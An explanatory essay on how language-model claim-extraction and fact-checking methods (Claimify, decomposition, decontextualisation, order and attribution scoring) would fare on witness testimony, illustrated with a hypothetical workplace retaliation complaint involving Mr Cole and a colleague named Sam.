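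Claimify could also extract more than a sentence supports. In Microsoft's example text, a description of the floods in Libya is followed by the sentence "Countries like Afghanistan and Sudan have experienced similar challenges to those of Libya." Claimify kept this sentence and produced six claims from it, that Afghanistan and Sudan had each experienced public health crises, catastrophic flooding and contaminated water. The original sentence doesn't specify which of Libya's troubles the other two countries shared. If Claimify treated Sam's sentence this way, the list would contain "Mr Cole told Sam to change the dates on inspection forms" and "Mr Cole cut Sam's shifts". Sam may have said only one of these things, so Mr Cole might have to answer an allegation that nobody had made.

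With the published settings, the disambiguation stage doesn't use the sentences after the one it is processing. Speakers often clarify a vague remark a moment later, but if the worker had added "her hours, I mean", the model would not have used that clarification.

The more recent *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) offers a third possibility. It extracts claims from the AI summaries above Google's search results, and its prompt requires the model to "keep the claim equally vague or omit it" when the text is vague. The model must also extract nothing from a statement with several plausible meanings, so Sam's sentence might still be lost. For testimony, the best entry would be something like "Sam told the worker that Mr Cole had done 'the same' to her", with a note for the investigator to ask the worker, and then Sam, what that meant. Claimify's designers did not have this option, because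 a chatbot's answer has no witness to question.

### Entailment and coverage

Metropolitansky and Larson judge a set of claims mainly by two standards. (They also test whether a claim has lost context that would change the verdict.)

One standard is entailment, which means that the claim must be true if the source text is true. The worker's account entails "Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts" but not "Mr Cole punished the worker", because every sentence of the account could be true even if he cut the shifts for another reason.

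The other standard is coverage, which means that the claims should capture the checkable content of the text and leave out the rest. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a method correctly recognised that a sentence contains a factual claim. Metropolitansky and Larson use the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" to show why this is too crude. A method that extracts "The American flag is iconic" would score as well as one that extracts the number of stars.

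They therefore break each sentence into separate pieces of information, called elements, and mark each one as verifiable or not. Recall is the share of verifiable elements that the claims cover. Precision is the share of covered elements that are verifiable. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low. One can also calculate these figures for the unverifiable elements, which the claims should leave out. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

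### How well Claimify did

The test texts were 396 answers that Microsoft's Copilot wrote to questions on many subjects. Three annotators labelled the 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a factual claim, with two people labelling each answer independently after the practice rounds. Their agreement, again with 1 as a perfect score, was only 0.44 when they first practised, but it improved to 0.54 on the next try and reached 0.72 on the remaining answers. It was 0.86 for the 82% of sentences where both annotators felt confident. One annotator was also an author of the paper and settled the disagreements in the final round. So even people who work with language software needed practice and discussion to agree on what counts as a factual claim in tidy written prose.

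Metropolitansky and Larson then ran Claimify and three other extractors on these answers, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The fourth system in the table, DnD, splits and rewrites sentences in a single prompt.

| System | Claims entailed by the text | Verifiable elements covered (recall) | Macro F1 for elements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 62.5% |
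| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 57.3% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 56.2% |

VeriScore is about as faithful as Claimify but misses nearly half of the checkable content. DnD misses the least, but it includes a lot of uncheckable content, and about one in nine of its claims doesn't follow from the text. Claimify has the best balance. Two other systems, AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT, only classify sentences by whether they contain factual content. They were correct about 82% of the time, compared with 92% for Claimify.

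Removing Claimify's selection stage cut macro F1 from 83.7% to 54.4%. The score was 74.7% when the model could drop sentences at that stage but not rewrite them, and 75.9% without the disambiguation stage. Entailment stayed between 97.7% and 98.3% in all three cases. Most of Claimify's advantage therefore comes from leaving content out, which also makes it risky for testimony.

The 99% figure relies on another prompt to GPT-4o, which decided which claims were entailed. When the researchers checked 80 of its decisions by hand, they disagreed with five, including three where it had accepted a claim that the text didn't support. One of these claims was that critics who were present at the 1889 World's Fair disliked the Eiffel Tower, but the text said only that some critics disliked the tower and that it was built for the fair. This is the same kind of error as joining the refusal to the cut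 in shifts. An error rate of 1% is hard to measure with a judge that makes mistakes more often than that. Even if the figure is exact, a list of 30 claims would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, assuming errors are independent.

Claimify missed about one in eight of the verifiable elements, and about a third of the elements it left out were verifiable. An investigator therefore can't assume that a statement missing from the list was only opinion. The real losses were somewhat larger, because the researchers excluded every sentence that Claimify had discarded as ambiguous before they calculated coverage.

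The choice of language model matters too. With DeepSeek-V3, Claimify's macro F1 was 76.7% and VeriScore's was 76.6%, and with Mistral Large they were almost as close. These models are all old now, and newer ones seem to miss fewer claims. *Peerify* (2026), which extracts claims from reviews of scientific papers, reports an F1 score of 0.915 for GPT-5-mini and 0.707 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Most of that gap was in recall. *Peerify* still used Qwen3-4B to build its whole dataset, partly because it was cheaper to run on many reviews. A police force with thousands of interviews might well make the same choice.

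### Two lists with the same score

Coverage scores give every element equal weight. Here are eight elements from the worker's account, sorted by Claimify's standards, and two lists that software might produce from them.

| Element | Checkable? | List A | List B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mr Cole spoke to the worker on 3 March | Yes | Missing | Included |
| He told the worker to change the dates on two forms | Yes | Included | Missing |
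| The worker refused | Yes | Included | Included |
| Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts | Yes | Included | Included |
| The cut came after the refusal | Yes | Included | Included |
| Sam told the worker about something similar | Yes | Included | Included |
| Mr Cole was scared of the audit | No | Included | Included |
| The worker felt threatened | No | Missing | Missing |

Each list covers five of the six checkable elements, so recall is 5/6. Each contains six elements, five of them checkable, so precision is also 5/6. Macro F1 is 2/3 for both. But List A omits a date, which the investigator can get by asking one question, while List B omits the most serious allegation in the account. A reader of List B would learn that the worker refused something and lost shifts, but not that the refusal may have involved falsified records.

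Weighting the elements differently would require someone to decide what is serious before the investigation begins, and fact-checkers already find it hard to agree on which claims are worth checking. It seems more practical to report the omissions themselves so that a person can read them.

### Chatbot answers and witness accounts

Metropolitansky and Larson chose Copilot's answers partly because Copilot had based them on web searches, so evidence for many of the claims was likely to exist online. Evidence of what happened in an office is seldom online. The researchers present their results as applying to one dataset, suggest trying political speeches and social media posts next, and recommend human oversight where mistakes could have serious consequences. Microsoft says Claimify is for research only.

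Some of this method should transfer well to interviews, which already consist of the questions and answers that Claimify expects. Under its prompt, "John" can count as a complete factual claim if the question was who runs the company. But if an investigator asks "So he cut your shifts to punish you?" and the worker says "I suppose so", the software might produce a confident claim made almost entirely of the investigator's words.

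Other rules fit testimony badly. The selection prompt excludes sentences about a lack of information, which removes a chatbot's apologies for finding nothing. The same rule could remove a witness's statement that "I didn't see who changed the rota", which is important to an investigator. Claimify may also accept a claim with no date, because it checks for words with several meanings rather than for missing dates. "Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts" is unambiguous by this standard, but the investigator needs to know which week to look up.

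Many other tests are easier than Claimify's. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) observes that extraction is trivial in most benchmarks because they use single, often artificial sentences. A test that presents sentences one at a time can't show how a system handles a phrase like "the same" when it refers to an earlier sentence.

### Tests on complaints and legal documents

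The closest published test to the worker's case, *ARGUS* (Kannan, Saseendran and colleagues, 2026), uses 153 written complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, from employment-discrimination cases in American federal courts. Its system first separates factual sentences, meaning those about concrete actions, communications, decisions or outcomes, from legal and rhetorical ones. The paper tests this step on 100 sentences, and its scores imply that only 13 were factual. GPT-5 found 12 of the 13 but wrongly marked 14 others as factual. LEGAL-BERT, a much smaller model trained on legal text, found 8 and wrongly marked one. Thirteen factual sentences are too few to rank the models with confidence. The sample also looks unusual, because 82% to 93% of sentences counted as factual in the districts with complete labels.

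The system then builds a map of who did what to whom, and records "after" and "causes" as different kinds of link, which would be useful in a case like the worker's. Four members of the team compared maps of 24 passages with the originals. They rated 78% as fully matching for one version of the system and 85% for another, although for the first version they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. When Kannan and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to map whole complaints in one go, it returned no events for two complaints out of five. Working through a document in stages seems safer, at least with models of that generation.

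Other projects extract allegations from official paperwork. *INACIA* (2024) describes a system for Brazil's federal audit court that extracts what a complainant alleges and what they want the court to do. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a system for Polish procurement appeals that records each allegation with the facts behind it and its status, such as whether the appellant has withdrawn it. The system marks an allegation as undecidable if crucial facts are missing or contradictory. An investigator could use the undecidable label for Sam's sentence until Sam has answered. *Automated Event Log Generation from Unstructured Text Using Finetuned LLMs* (2026) turns police reports into sequences of events. It gives the model a fixed list of permitted activities, which makes it possible to catch invented types of event, but not a permitted event that never took place.

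All of these texts come from people who write for officials, often lawyers. Some tests use interviews, but they don't measure claim extraction. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compares models with experts at assigning codes to interview transcripts, including a refugee's description of life in a camp. *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding* (2025) labels the themes and emotions in Japanese American oral histories, and concludes that full automation isn't good enough for such high-stakes work.

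No published study appears to have tested claim extraction on spoken, first-person testimony, but Calder and colleagues list possible police uses for it. These include turning an interview transcript into a chronological statement, finding passages in different statements that corroborate each other, and identifying legal points a statement has not yet addressed.

### Copying the words or rewriting them

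Claimify rewords the claims it extracts. Software can instead copy the relevant passage exactly, which is called verbatim extraction. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, instruct their model to copy claims word for word when it checks AI-written text, because they worry that a paraphrase might silently correct what the text says. A paraphrase might also correct a witness's odd or mistaken wording, which may matter later.

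A model told to copy a passage may still change it. Bendová and colleagues compared 100 passages their model had extracted from Slovak verdicts with the originals. Only 26 were identical, although 97 were at least 95% the same, character by character. The model's outputs averaged 1,257 characters, so a 5% difference is about 63 characters, more than enough to omit a "not". The researchers solved the problem with ordinary code that finds the best-matching passage in the verdict and saves it in place of the model's version. If nothing in the verdict is similar enough, the software reports a failure. The saved text therefore always comes from the verdict, though the model can still pick the wrong passage.

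Copied sentences can be unclear out of context because people don't speak in self-contained sentences. "I refused" may be an accurate quotation, but a reader can't check it without knowing who refused what. Oukelmoun and colleagues report that their system's main weakness is pronouns separated from the words they refer to, which can make a correct claim appear to contradict the source. Rewriting the sentence solves this, but the software may choose the wrong meaning. Neither their study nor the one by Bendová and colleagues compared copying with rewriting on the same texts, so it isn't known which causes more errors overall.

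Software can keep both a rewritten claim and the speaker's original words. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that answer financial questions, has its extractor write each claim as a standalone sentence and link it to the smallest passage that states it. An investigator could then read "The worker refused to change the dates on two inspection forms" beside the original "I refused" and see what the software had added.

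For testimony, though, the smallest passage is probably too short. "He had done the same to her" is an exact quotation, but without the three words before it, the quotation seems to describe something the worker witnessed. The linked source span should include at least the whole sentence and any earlier sentence that a phrase like "the same" refers to.

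## Splitting an account without losing its context

Readers see what surrounded a claim only if they look at its source span. The investigator will mostly work from the claims themselves, and so will probably miss anything the software drops when it splits the account.

Splitting, or decomposition, is useful because a statement with several parts can be partly right. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that a prime minister announced a $50 billion stimulus and that unemployment fell to 3.8%. Evidence about the stimulus has no bearing on unemployment, but software that judges the whole sentence at once may approve all of it on evidence for half. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its system repeatedly made this error when it left a compound statement whole. An investigator could make the same mistake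 with the worker's second sentence if the rota confirms the cut in shifts and nobody separately asks whether the worker refused anything.

### Where to stop

It's much less clear how finely to split a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits into one claim for each state. Those can be split further, into claims such as "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". Partly for this reason, they didn't score extractors on how finely they split claims.

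*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compared six methods of splitting text into claims, using the same set of biographies of 500 people, written by twelve language models. Depending on the method, a biography yielded an average of 20.0 to 42.3 claims that its own sentences supported. The method that split the text most finely draws on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's view that all facts consist of properties of single things and relations between things. Even that method didn't separate the day, month and year of Alfred Hitchcock's death.

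The share of each biography that Wikipedia appeared to support also changed with the method, although the biographies were identical. The same can happen in an investigation. Suppose the only evidence is a rota with Mr Cole's name on it. If the claims are the instruction, the refusal and the cut, the investigator can establish one of the three. If the software splits the cut into "The worker had shifts in February", "The worker had fewer shifts in March" and "Mr Cole made the change", the investigator can establish three of the five. Someone who read that "60% of the claims were established" would therefore learn very little about the strength of the complaint.

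Tran and colleagues use grammar to decide when to stop splitting a claim. Their software flags a claim if it contains two subjects with their own verbs joined by a word like "and", an adverbial clause (such as one beginning with "because"), or a relative clause with its own subject. It then splits the claim at that point. This rule gives a definite stopping point, but it suits testimony badly because it treats a connection between two events as a reason to split them. It would split both "I refused, and after that he cut my shifts" and "Whenever he closed the office door I felt threatened".

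It makes more sense for an investigator to stop splitting a claim when its parts could no longer receive different findings. The two inspection forms need separate claims only if Mr Cole admits to one and denies the other.

### Whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate

Many fact-checking systems split text to improve their verdicts, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared three splitting methods with no splitting, using checking software of different strengths. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) varied the evidence that accompanied each part. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

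| Test | Measure | Whole text | After splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues: Wikipedia claims, weaker checker | Balanced accuracy | 54.8% | 52.2% to 56.9% |
| Hu and colleagues: Wikipedia claims, stronger checker | Balanced accuracy | 80.0% | 71.1% to 76.8% |
| Hu and colleagues: ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini as checker | Balanced accuracy | 65.3% | 57.9% to 67.3% |
| Akhter and colleagues: rumours, matching evidence and the correct verdict for each part | Macro F1 | 56.4% | 62.7% |
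| Akhter and colleagues: rumours, all the evidence repeated and the correct verdict for each part | Macro F1 | 56.4% | 58.7% |
| Akhter and colleagues: claims on many subjects, all the evidence repeated, no verdicts | Macro F1 | 75.5% | 68.8% |

Hu and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off between simpler claims, which are easier to judge, and the errors that each split and each extra search for evidence can introduce. In their model, accuracy after splitting is A × (1 − E), where A is the checker's accuracy on the simpler claims and E is the combined error from splitting and searching. As an invented example, suppose splitting raises a strong checker's A from 80% to 90% but also raises E from 5% to 20%. Its overall accuracy falls from 76% to 72%. With the same rise in E, a weak checker whose A rises from 55% to 75% improves from about 52% to 60%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure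 E directly, but the model fits their finding that splitting mostly helped weaker checkers and longer texts.

Other results also give little support to splitting claims as finely as possible. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's results and cost two to four times as much. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), turning numerical claims into sub-questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some questions led the model to side issues. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) uses the checker's confidence to learn how finely to split. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that forcing short claims into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how reduced accuracy, while a method that adapted to each claim came much closer to the accuracy of checking the claim whole.

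Akhter and colleagues split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 parts and had people mark the sentences in news articles that bore on each part. Splitting clearly improved the score when the model received both this matched evidence and the correct human verdict on every part, but nobody has those verdicts in a live investigation. With matched evidence and no verdicts, the model scored 54.9%, slightly worse than without splitting. When the same language model first had to predict the verdicts itself, it scored 59.6% with matched evidence but only 43.4% with all the evidence repeated for every part.

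Akhter and colleagues also argue that leaving a part "unverified" does less harm than guessing wrongly. That seems right for an investigation, but their numbers barely support it. With matched evidence, a different kind of software abstained more often, and its verdicts led to a slightly lower score, 58.4%.

All of these tests score a single verdict on the whole text, but an investigator needs a separate finding on each claim. Splitting is therefore worthwhile even if it doesn't make an overall verdict more accurate. The lesson about evidence still applies, so software should receive the rota with the claim about shifts and the forms with the claim about dates, rather than the whole case file with each.

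### Making a claim stand alone

Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that it can stand alone. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, define it as requiring that a reader can interpret the rewritten sentence without any context, and that the sentence is true in exactly the circumstances in which the original was true in its context.

This definition deliberately excludes what a speaker suggests without stating. In the paper's example, Susan asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup, and Jon replies that their best result was reaching the 2018 final. Jon implies that the answer is no, but the rewritten sentence only has to keep the fact about the final. Likewise, "After the worker refused to change the dates, Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts" is a valid rewriting because it keeps the order of events, which the worker stated. It doesn't have to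 keep the suggestion that the refusal was the reason.

Annotators could also delete linking words such as "therefore" when they made no sense out of context. If the worker had said "So he cut my shifts", that edit would remove the only word linking the cut to a reason.

Only about 30% of the Wikipedia sentences in the study could stand alone as written. Annotators could fix over 60% with small edits, but judged roughly 10% too hard to rewrite, often because they were part of a story. The share is probably higher for testimony, because a worker's account of a dispute is also a story. Choi and colleagues excluded plot summaries because stories are hard to split this way, and found in a pilot that newspaper and literary text was substantially harder than encyclopaedia text.

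Too much context can also make a claim harder to support. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss a claim that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won an athletics medal. If the claim gives only her name, evidence about another Ann Jansson might seem to confirm it. But if it also includes her date of birth and her club, a source that omits those details can't fully support it. They therefore want a claim to identify its subject uniquely while adding as little as possible. Among versions that identify the subject uniquely, they consider the best to be the one that the most documents could support.

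One test of the method used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. Checking was correct for 68.7% of the claims without added context and 74.7% of the claims the method had rewritten. A simpler prompt that added context more freely scored 76.2%. But when people reviewed 25 claims from each, they judged that 56% of the simpler prompt's claims contained too much information, compared with 24% of the method's. In a separate experiment, between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewritten claims had extra details that could make a supported claim look unsupported.

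"Mr Cole, who was scared of the audit, cut the worker's shifts" would have this fault, because the rota can't support the part about the audit. Metropolitansky and Larson add that the method relies on the model's existing information about people with the same name. If two Sams work in the same office, the model has no information about them, so someone has to ask the worker which one they meant.

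### Comparing the short claim with the full one

Metropolitansky and Larson think that asking whether a claim has "enough" context is too subjective. Their example is a sentence saying that John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's free-market views on a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false, although this doesn't contradict the original sentence. By contrast, the claim that "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" by halting the Florida recount doesn't name the court, but this is harmless because only one court fits.

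So they compare the outcomes, in three steps:

1. A language model writes the fullest version of the claim, with all the relevant context. Here, that would mention the podcast and electric vehicles. If nothing is missing, the test ends.
2. Software searches for evidence twice, once with the short claim and once with the full one.
3. A model decides whether each claim's evidence supports it. If the short claim passes, the model also checks whether the same evidence supports the full claim.

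The table gives the seven possible outcomes for Claimify, their extractor, with Bing as the search engine.

| Outcome | Share of claims | Desirable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No context is missing | 16.3% | Yes |
| Both claims pass, and the short claim's evidence also supports the full claim | 47.7% | Yes |
| Both pass, but the short claim's evidence doesn't support the full claim | 7.0% | No |
| Only the short claim passes in its own search, but its evidence also supports the full claim | 6.2% | Yes |
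| Only the short claim passes, and its evidence doesn't support the full claim | 7.5% | No |
| Only the full claim passes | 5.0% | No |
| Neither passes | 10.4% | Yes |

A case can be rejected even when both claims pass, because a claim taken out of context may pass on evidence for a different meaning. "Miller has been described as an architect" could pass on evidence about a man who designs buildings, when the original sentence called Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

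In total, 80.5% of Claimify's outcomes were desirable with Bing and 80.6% with Google. VeriScore, which missed nearly half of the checkable content, reached 79.3% with Bing, a difference that could be due to chance. With either search engine, about one in five of Claimify's claims lacked context that would have changed the verdict or the evidence for it.

This test could be useful in a workplace investigation if the employer's records replaced the search engine. For example, the short claim might be "Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts", and the full claim might add "after the worker refused to change the dates on 3 March". If the rota shows that he made the cut in February, the short claim passes and the full one fails, which means the extractor dropped something important.

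Private disputes often have no such record, and the test then gives misleading results. Metropolitansky and Larson count a claim as unsupported when a search finds nothing. If neither version has any evidence, the outcome is "neither passes", which they count as desirable. An extractor that stripped all the context from the worker's account could therefore get a perfect score from a web search, because the web has nothing about Mr Cole.

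### Two true claims and a missing accusation

Split in the usual way, "I refused, and after that he cut my shifts" becomes:

- The worker refused to change the dates.
- Mr Cole cut the worker's shifts.

Both claims follow from the account and neither contains an error, but they leave out the alleged retaliation. Mr Cole could agree with both without admitting any wrongdoing. Hu and colleagues list "missing logical relationships", including causal ones, among the errors they found in cases where splitting had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

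A third claim, "The cut came after the refusal", restores the order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) showed in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* that many systems don't check order at all. They had a language model retell 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, each with the same events in a different order. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and goes out with John. Each event in the altered version is still true, but the outing comes first and so seems to have provoked the violence.

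FActScore, which checks small facts one by one, scored 50.45 (chance is 50) at telling the accurate summaries from the altered ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.23 when it judged the whole text. These are old models, and newer ones may do better on the whole text. But a method that checks each fact separately can't detect a change in order, however good its model is.

Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, multiplies the share of correct events by an order score, which is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. It separately scores facts that don't depend on order. Suppose a summary of the worker's account puts the cut first, then the instruction, then the refusal. All three events are correct, but two of the three pairs are reversed, so the order score and the total are both 1/3. DoveScore reached 65.25 on the same test, which is better than FActScore but still poor, and it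 can't represent causes.

### Recording the links

A better record would keep the separate claims and add the links between them, each with its own evidence. In the worker's account, these would be the main ones:

| Link | What it connects | Basis in the account | What could test it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence | The refusal and the cut | "after that" | A dated log of changes to the rota |
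| Alleged cause | The refusal and the cut | Suggested by the order, not stated | The worker's answer to a direct question, then Mr Cole's reasons and other people's hours |
| Pattern across people | The worker's experience and Sam's | "the same", which is unclear | Sam's account and her rota |
| Pattern over time | The closed door and the feeling of threat | "Whenever", with no dates | Dates from the worker, colleagues' recollections |

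The investigator can then establish both events but reject the link between them, or find that the cut followed the refusal without deciding what caused it. A log of rota changes becomes useful evidence of the order of events, even if it might not be useful evidence of either event alone.

Some current systems deliberately leave out the links between claims. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which checks answers to financial questions, uses claims that "have no dependency structure" so that it can check and audit each one independently. This makes errors easier to locate, but a record with links can keep that advantage because each event still has its own evidence and finding. The federal-complaints system that maps "after" and "causes" separately shows that software can produce such links, though people would have to check them.

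The software should record a link between claims only where the speaker's words make one, and mark any other possible link as a question. Eight claims have 28 possible pairs, and a model asked to connect them will probably find plausible connections that nobody alleged. If the worker, when asked, says "I don't know why he did it", the record should keep the sequence of events and drop the alleged cause.

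The parts also need to be recombined at the end. *The Warrant Gap* proposes a test of whether the reasons given for a verdict still hold when combined with the full claim. An investigator could apply it by comparing the findings with the worker's original sentence to see whether they answer it. Findings that the refusal and the cut each happened would not be enough.

### When the wrong lies in the pattern

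Coercive control is hard to capture in a list of separate claims because it is a pattern of behaviour. One person dominates another, usually a partner or relative, for instance by isolating them, watching them or controlling their money. In England and Wales, the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence only if the behaviour is repeated or continuous and has a serious effect on the victim.

Suppose someone tells the police, "He checked my phone most nights. If I'd been to see my sister he wouldn't speak to me for days, so I stopped going." A typical extractor might return four claims: he checked the speaker's phone, the speaker visited her sister, he did not speak to her, and she stopped visiting. An officer reading only these might reasonably see nothing to investigate. The record should include "most nights", "if" and "so" as links, because the seriousness of the account depends on the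 repetition, condition and effect they express.

Common features of fact-checking software would make this worse. Tran and colleagues' system removes near-duplicate claims, which is sensible for an encyclopaedia. But in testimony, twelve similar descriptions of a man checking a phone may refer to twelve separate incidents, and deleting eleven of them would remove the evidence of a pattern.

The rules for combining verdicts are also unsuitable. *MiniCheck* counts a statement as supported only if every part is. Hu and colleagues use the harmonic mean, an average that one low score pulls down sharply, and require it to exceed 0.5. If three incidents score 0.9 and a fourth scores 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.3, so the software would reject the whole statement, even though three well-supported incidents may be enough to establish a pattern.

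Repeated harassment at work raises the same problem. Mr Cole can't easily answer an allegation about what happened "whenever" he closed the door, and the worker probably can't date every occasion. A workable compromise is to record the repetition as one claim, with a few specific occasions attached. The investigator can then make a finding on each occasion and, separately, on whether it kept happening. It also helps to ask how often it happened, when it started, and whether Mr Cole ever closed the door without the worker feeling threatened.

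That last question matters because lists can also create patterns. Ten ordinary events may look sinister when listed together. If Mr Cole closed his door for every phone call, the record should include that too.

### An earlier solution from human rights work

Human rights groups faced this problem long before language models, because one testimony may describe several victims, several perpetrators and many separate acts. *Who did what to whom?* (Ball, 1996), a training manual, addresses it with a database that stores acts, victims, perpetrators and sources as separate, linked entries. The people who enter the data, called coders, classify each act using a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of defined terms.

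Patrick Ball had begun designing such databases in El Salvador in 1991. According to the ACLU's short biography *Patrick Ball*, a local human rights commission used them to link 7,000 testimonies to the officers who commanded the units responsible. The local commission gave dossiers on more than 400 senior officers to the country's Truth Commission and to the body that reviewed officers' records after the civil war. Few witnesses could have known that what happened to them and what happened in another town took place under the same commander.

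In the worker's case, Mr Cole would have one entry, linked to his acts against the worker and against Sam. At first, the worker would be the source for both. If Sam then confirms that Mr Cole cut her shifts, she becomes a second source for that act, which is still counted once, whereas a plain list of claims might count it twice.

The usual way to check the reliability of such coding is to give two people the same testimonies and measure how often their entries match. They would probably agree that Mr Cole closed a door, but might disagree on whether to code it as "intimidation". If the definitions are the problem, the group can rewrite them and test again. High agreement shows that coders apply the vocabulary consistently, but not that the witness is right or that the vocabulary suits the events. If the list has no neutral term for closing a door, both coders may choose "intimidation", agreeing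 on a judgement that the worker never made. The question in the manual's title leaves out why something happened, so an alleged cause needs its own link.

The database is also limited by whose accounts enter it. HURIDOCS's *A Conversation with Patrick Ball, vice president of the Benetech HRDAG* (2011) warns that statistics from such databases may reveal more about the organisation that collected the testimonies than about the violence. An employer that links complaints across departments is likely to face a similar problem. Five linked complaints about Mr Cole and none about another supervisor may mean that Mr Cole behaves worse, or that his staff feel safer complaining.

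## Preserving who said it and how certain they were

Two complaints about Mr Cole are stronger evidence than one only if two people each know something about him independently. If a colleague repeats what the worker said about Sam, the investigator has two statements, but both rest on Sam's experience alone. To notice this, the investigator needs to know where each claim came from, which software often loses when it rewrites a sentence.

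When software extracts a claim from testimony, it can leave out who said it, how they knew, and how certain they were. A speaker may have seen or heard something, been told it, or inferred it, and may be sure or unsure in each case. A worker who says "I'm sure he changed the rota, because only supervisors can log in" is certain, but is inferring. Another who says "I saw someone at his computer, I think it was him" is an eyewitness who is unsure who they saw. Software could reduce both statements to "Mr Cole changed the rota", and the investigator wouldn't know whether to check who has a login or ask how well the worker could see.

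Attribution is the record of who said something and how they came to know it. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks uncertainty, such as "I think" or "about".

### Evidentiality and FactBank

Linguists call the marking of how a speaker knows something evidentiality. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, cites the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald's work on the many languages whose grammar requires it. Their speakers can't state a fact without indicating whether they saw it, inferred it or heard it from someone. In Turkish, for example, one past-tense ending suits events the speaker witnessed, and another suits events the speaker heard about or inferred. English makes this optional, so if someone deletes "Sam told me" from the worker's sentence, the rest is still grammatical and no reader will notice a gap.

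FactBank, a collection of news texts that Saurí and Pustejovsky published in 2009, marks how certain each event is and according to whom. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) lists the values as certain, probable and possible, each either positive or negative. The worker who refused to change the dates is certain they were not changed, which is a certain negative. "Certain" describes how the source presents the event, so Mr Cole can be certain that they were changed.

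Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, explain the scheme with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers". The writer is committed to the company having said this, but not to the routers going. That event is certain according to Trurit and unknown according to the writer. The same method works on an investigator's note that reads "The worker said that Sam had told them that Mr Cole had done the same to her":

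| Event | According to the investigator | According to the worker | According to Sam, as the worker reports her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The worker said this | Certain | Certain | No view reported |
| Sam told the worker about Mr Cole | Unknown | Certain | No view reported |
| Mr Cole did "the same" to Sam | Unknown | Unknown | Certain |

The worker may well believe Sam, but we can't tell from the sentence. DeFacto, a program by FactBank's creators, also records when each source took its view, according to *Towards an Inferential Lexicon of Event Selecting Predicates for French* (2017). That would matter if Sam said one thing in March and another in June.

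This kind of labelling has been hard for language models. Murzaku and Rambow tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025. The best F1 score was 78.9% for the writer's own view of events but only 25.3% for the views of people mentioned in the text. The scoring was strict, requiring the event, source and label all to match, and newer models may do better. But the most common type of error was naming the wrong source, often the writer instead of the person the writer was reporting, which would attribute Sam's claim to the worker.

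Even a correct label doesn't show how Sam knows what she reports. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) distinguishes a report from someone who directly established a fact from one that has passed through a go-between, and points out that "X told me" fits either. Sam knows whether she lost shifts, but she may have only heard from someone else that Mr Cole was responsible, so the investigator should ask her how she knows.

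Lawyers use "hearsay" differently. In American federal courts, it means an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a witness whose friend Susan told her that Tom was in town. Susan's statement is hearsay if it is used to prove that Tom was there. Similarly, Sam's remark is hearsay if it is used to prove that Mr Cole cut her shifts, but not if it is used only to explain why the worker was afraid of him. A workplace investigator doesn't have to apply this rule, but it is one more reason to keep the two claims in Sam's sentence separate.

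### Four versions of Sam's sentence

Each version in this table drops something that the one above it keeps.

| Version | What the investigator would probably do | Effect on Mr Cole | Effect on Sam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The worker said, "Sam told me he had done the same to her." | Ask the worker what "the same" meant, then ask Sam | He learns that the claim is second-hand, if he hears it before Sam has spoken | She can confirm it, correct it or decline to take part |
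| Sam said that Mr Cole had done the same to her. | Assume that Sam has already given evidence, and count her as a second witness | He seems to have two accusers | She seems to have complained, and may appear to change her story later |
| Mr Cole has reportedly done the same to Sam. | Ask around the team, without knowing who made the claim | He has to answer a rumour and can't challenge its source | Colleagues may discuss her before anyone has spoken to her |
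| Mr Cole did the same to Sam. | Treat it as background and ask whether there is a pattern | He starts with a finding against him | Nobody sees a need to ask her |

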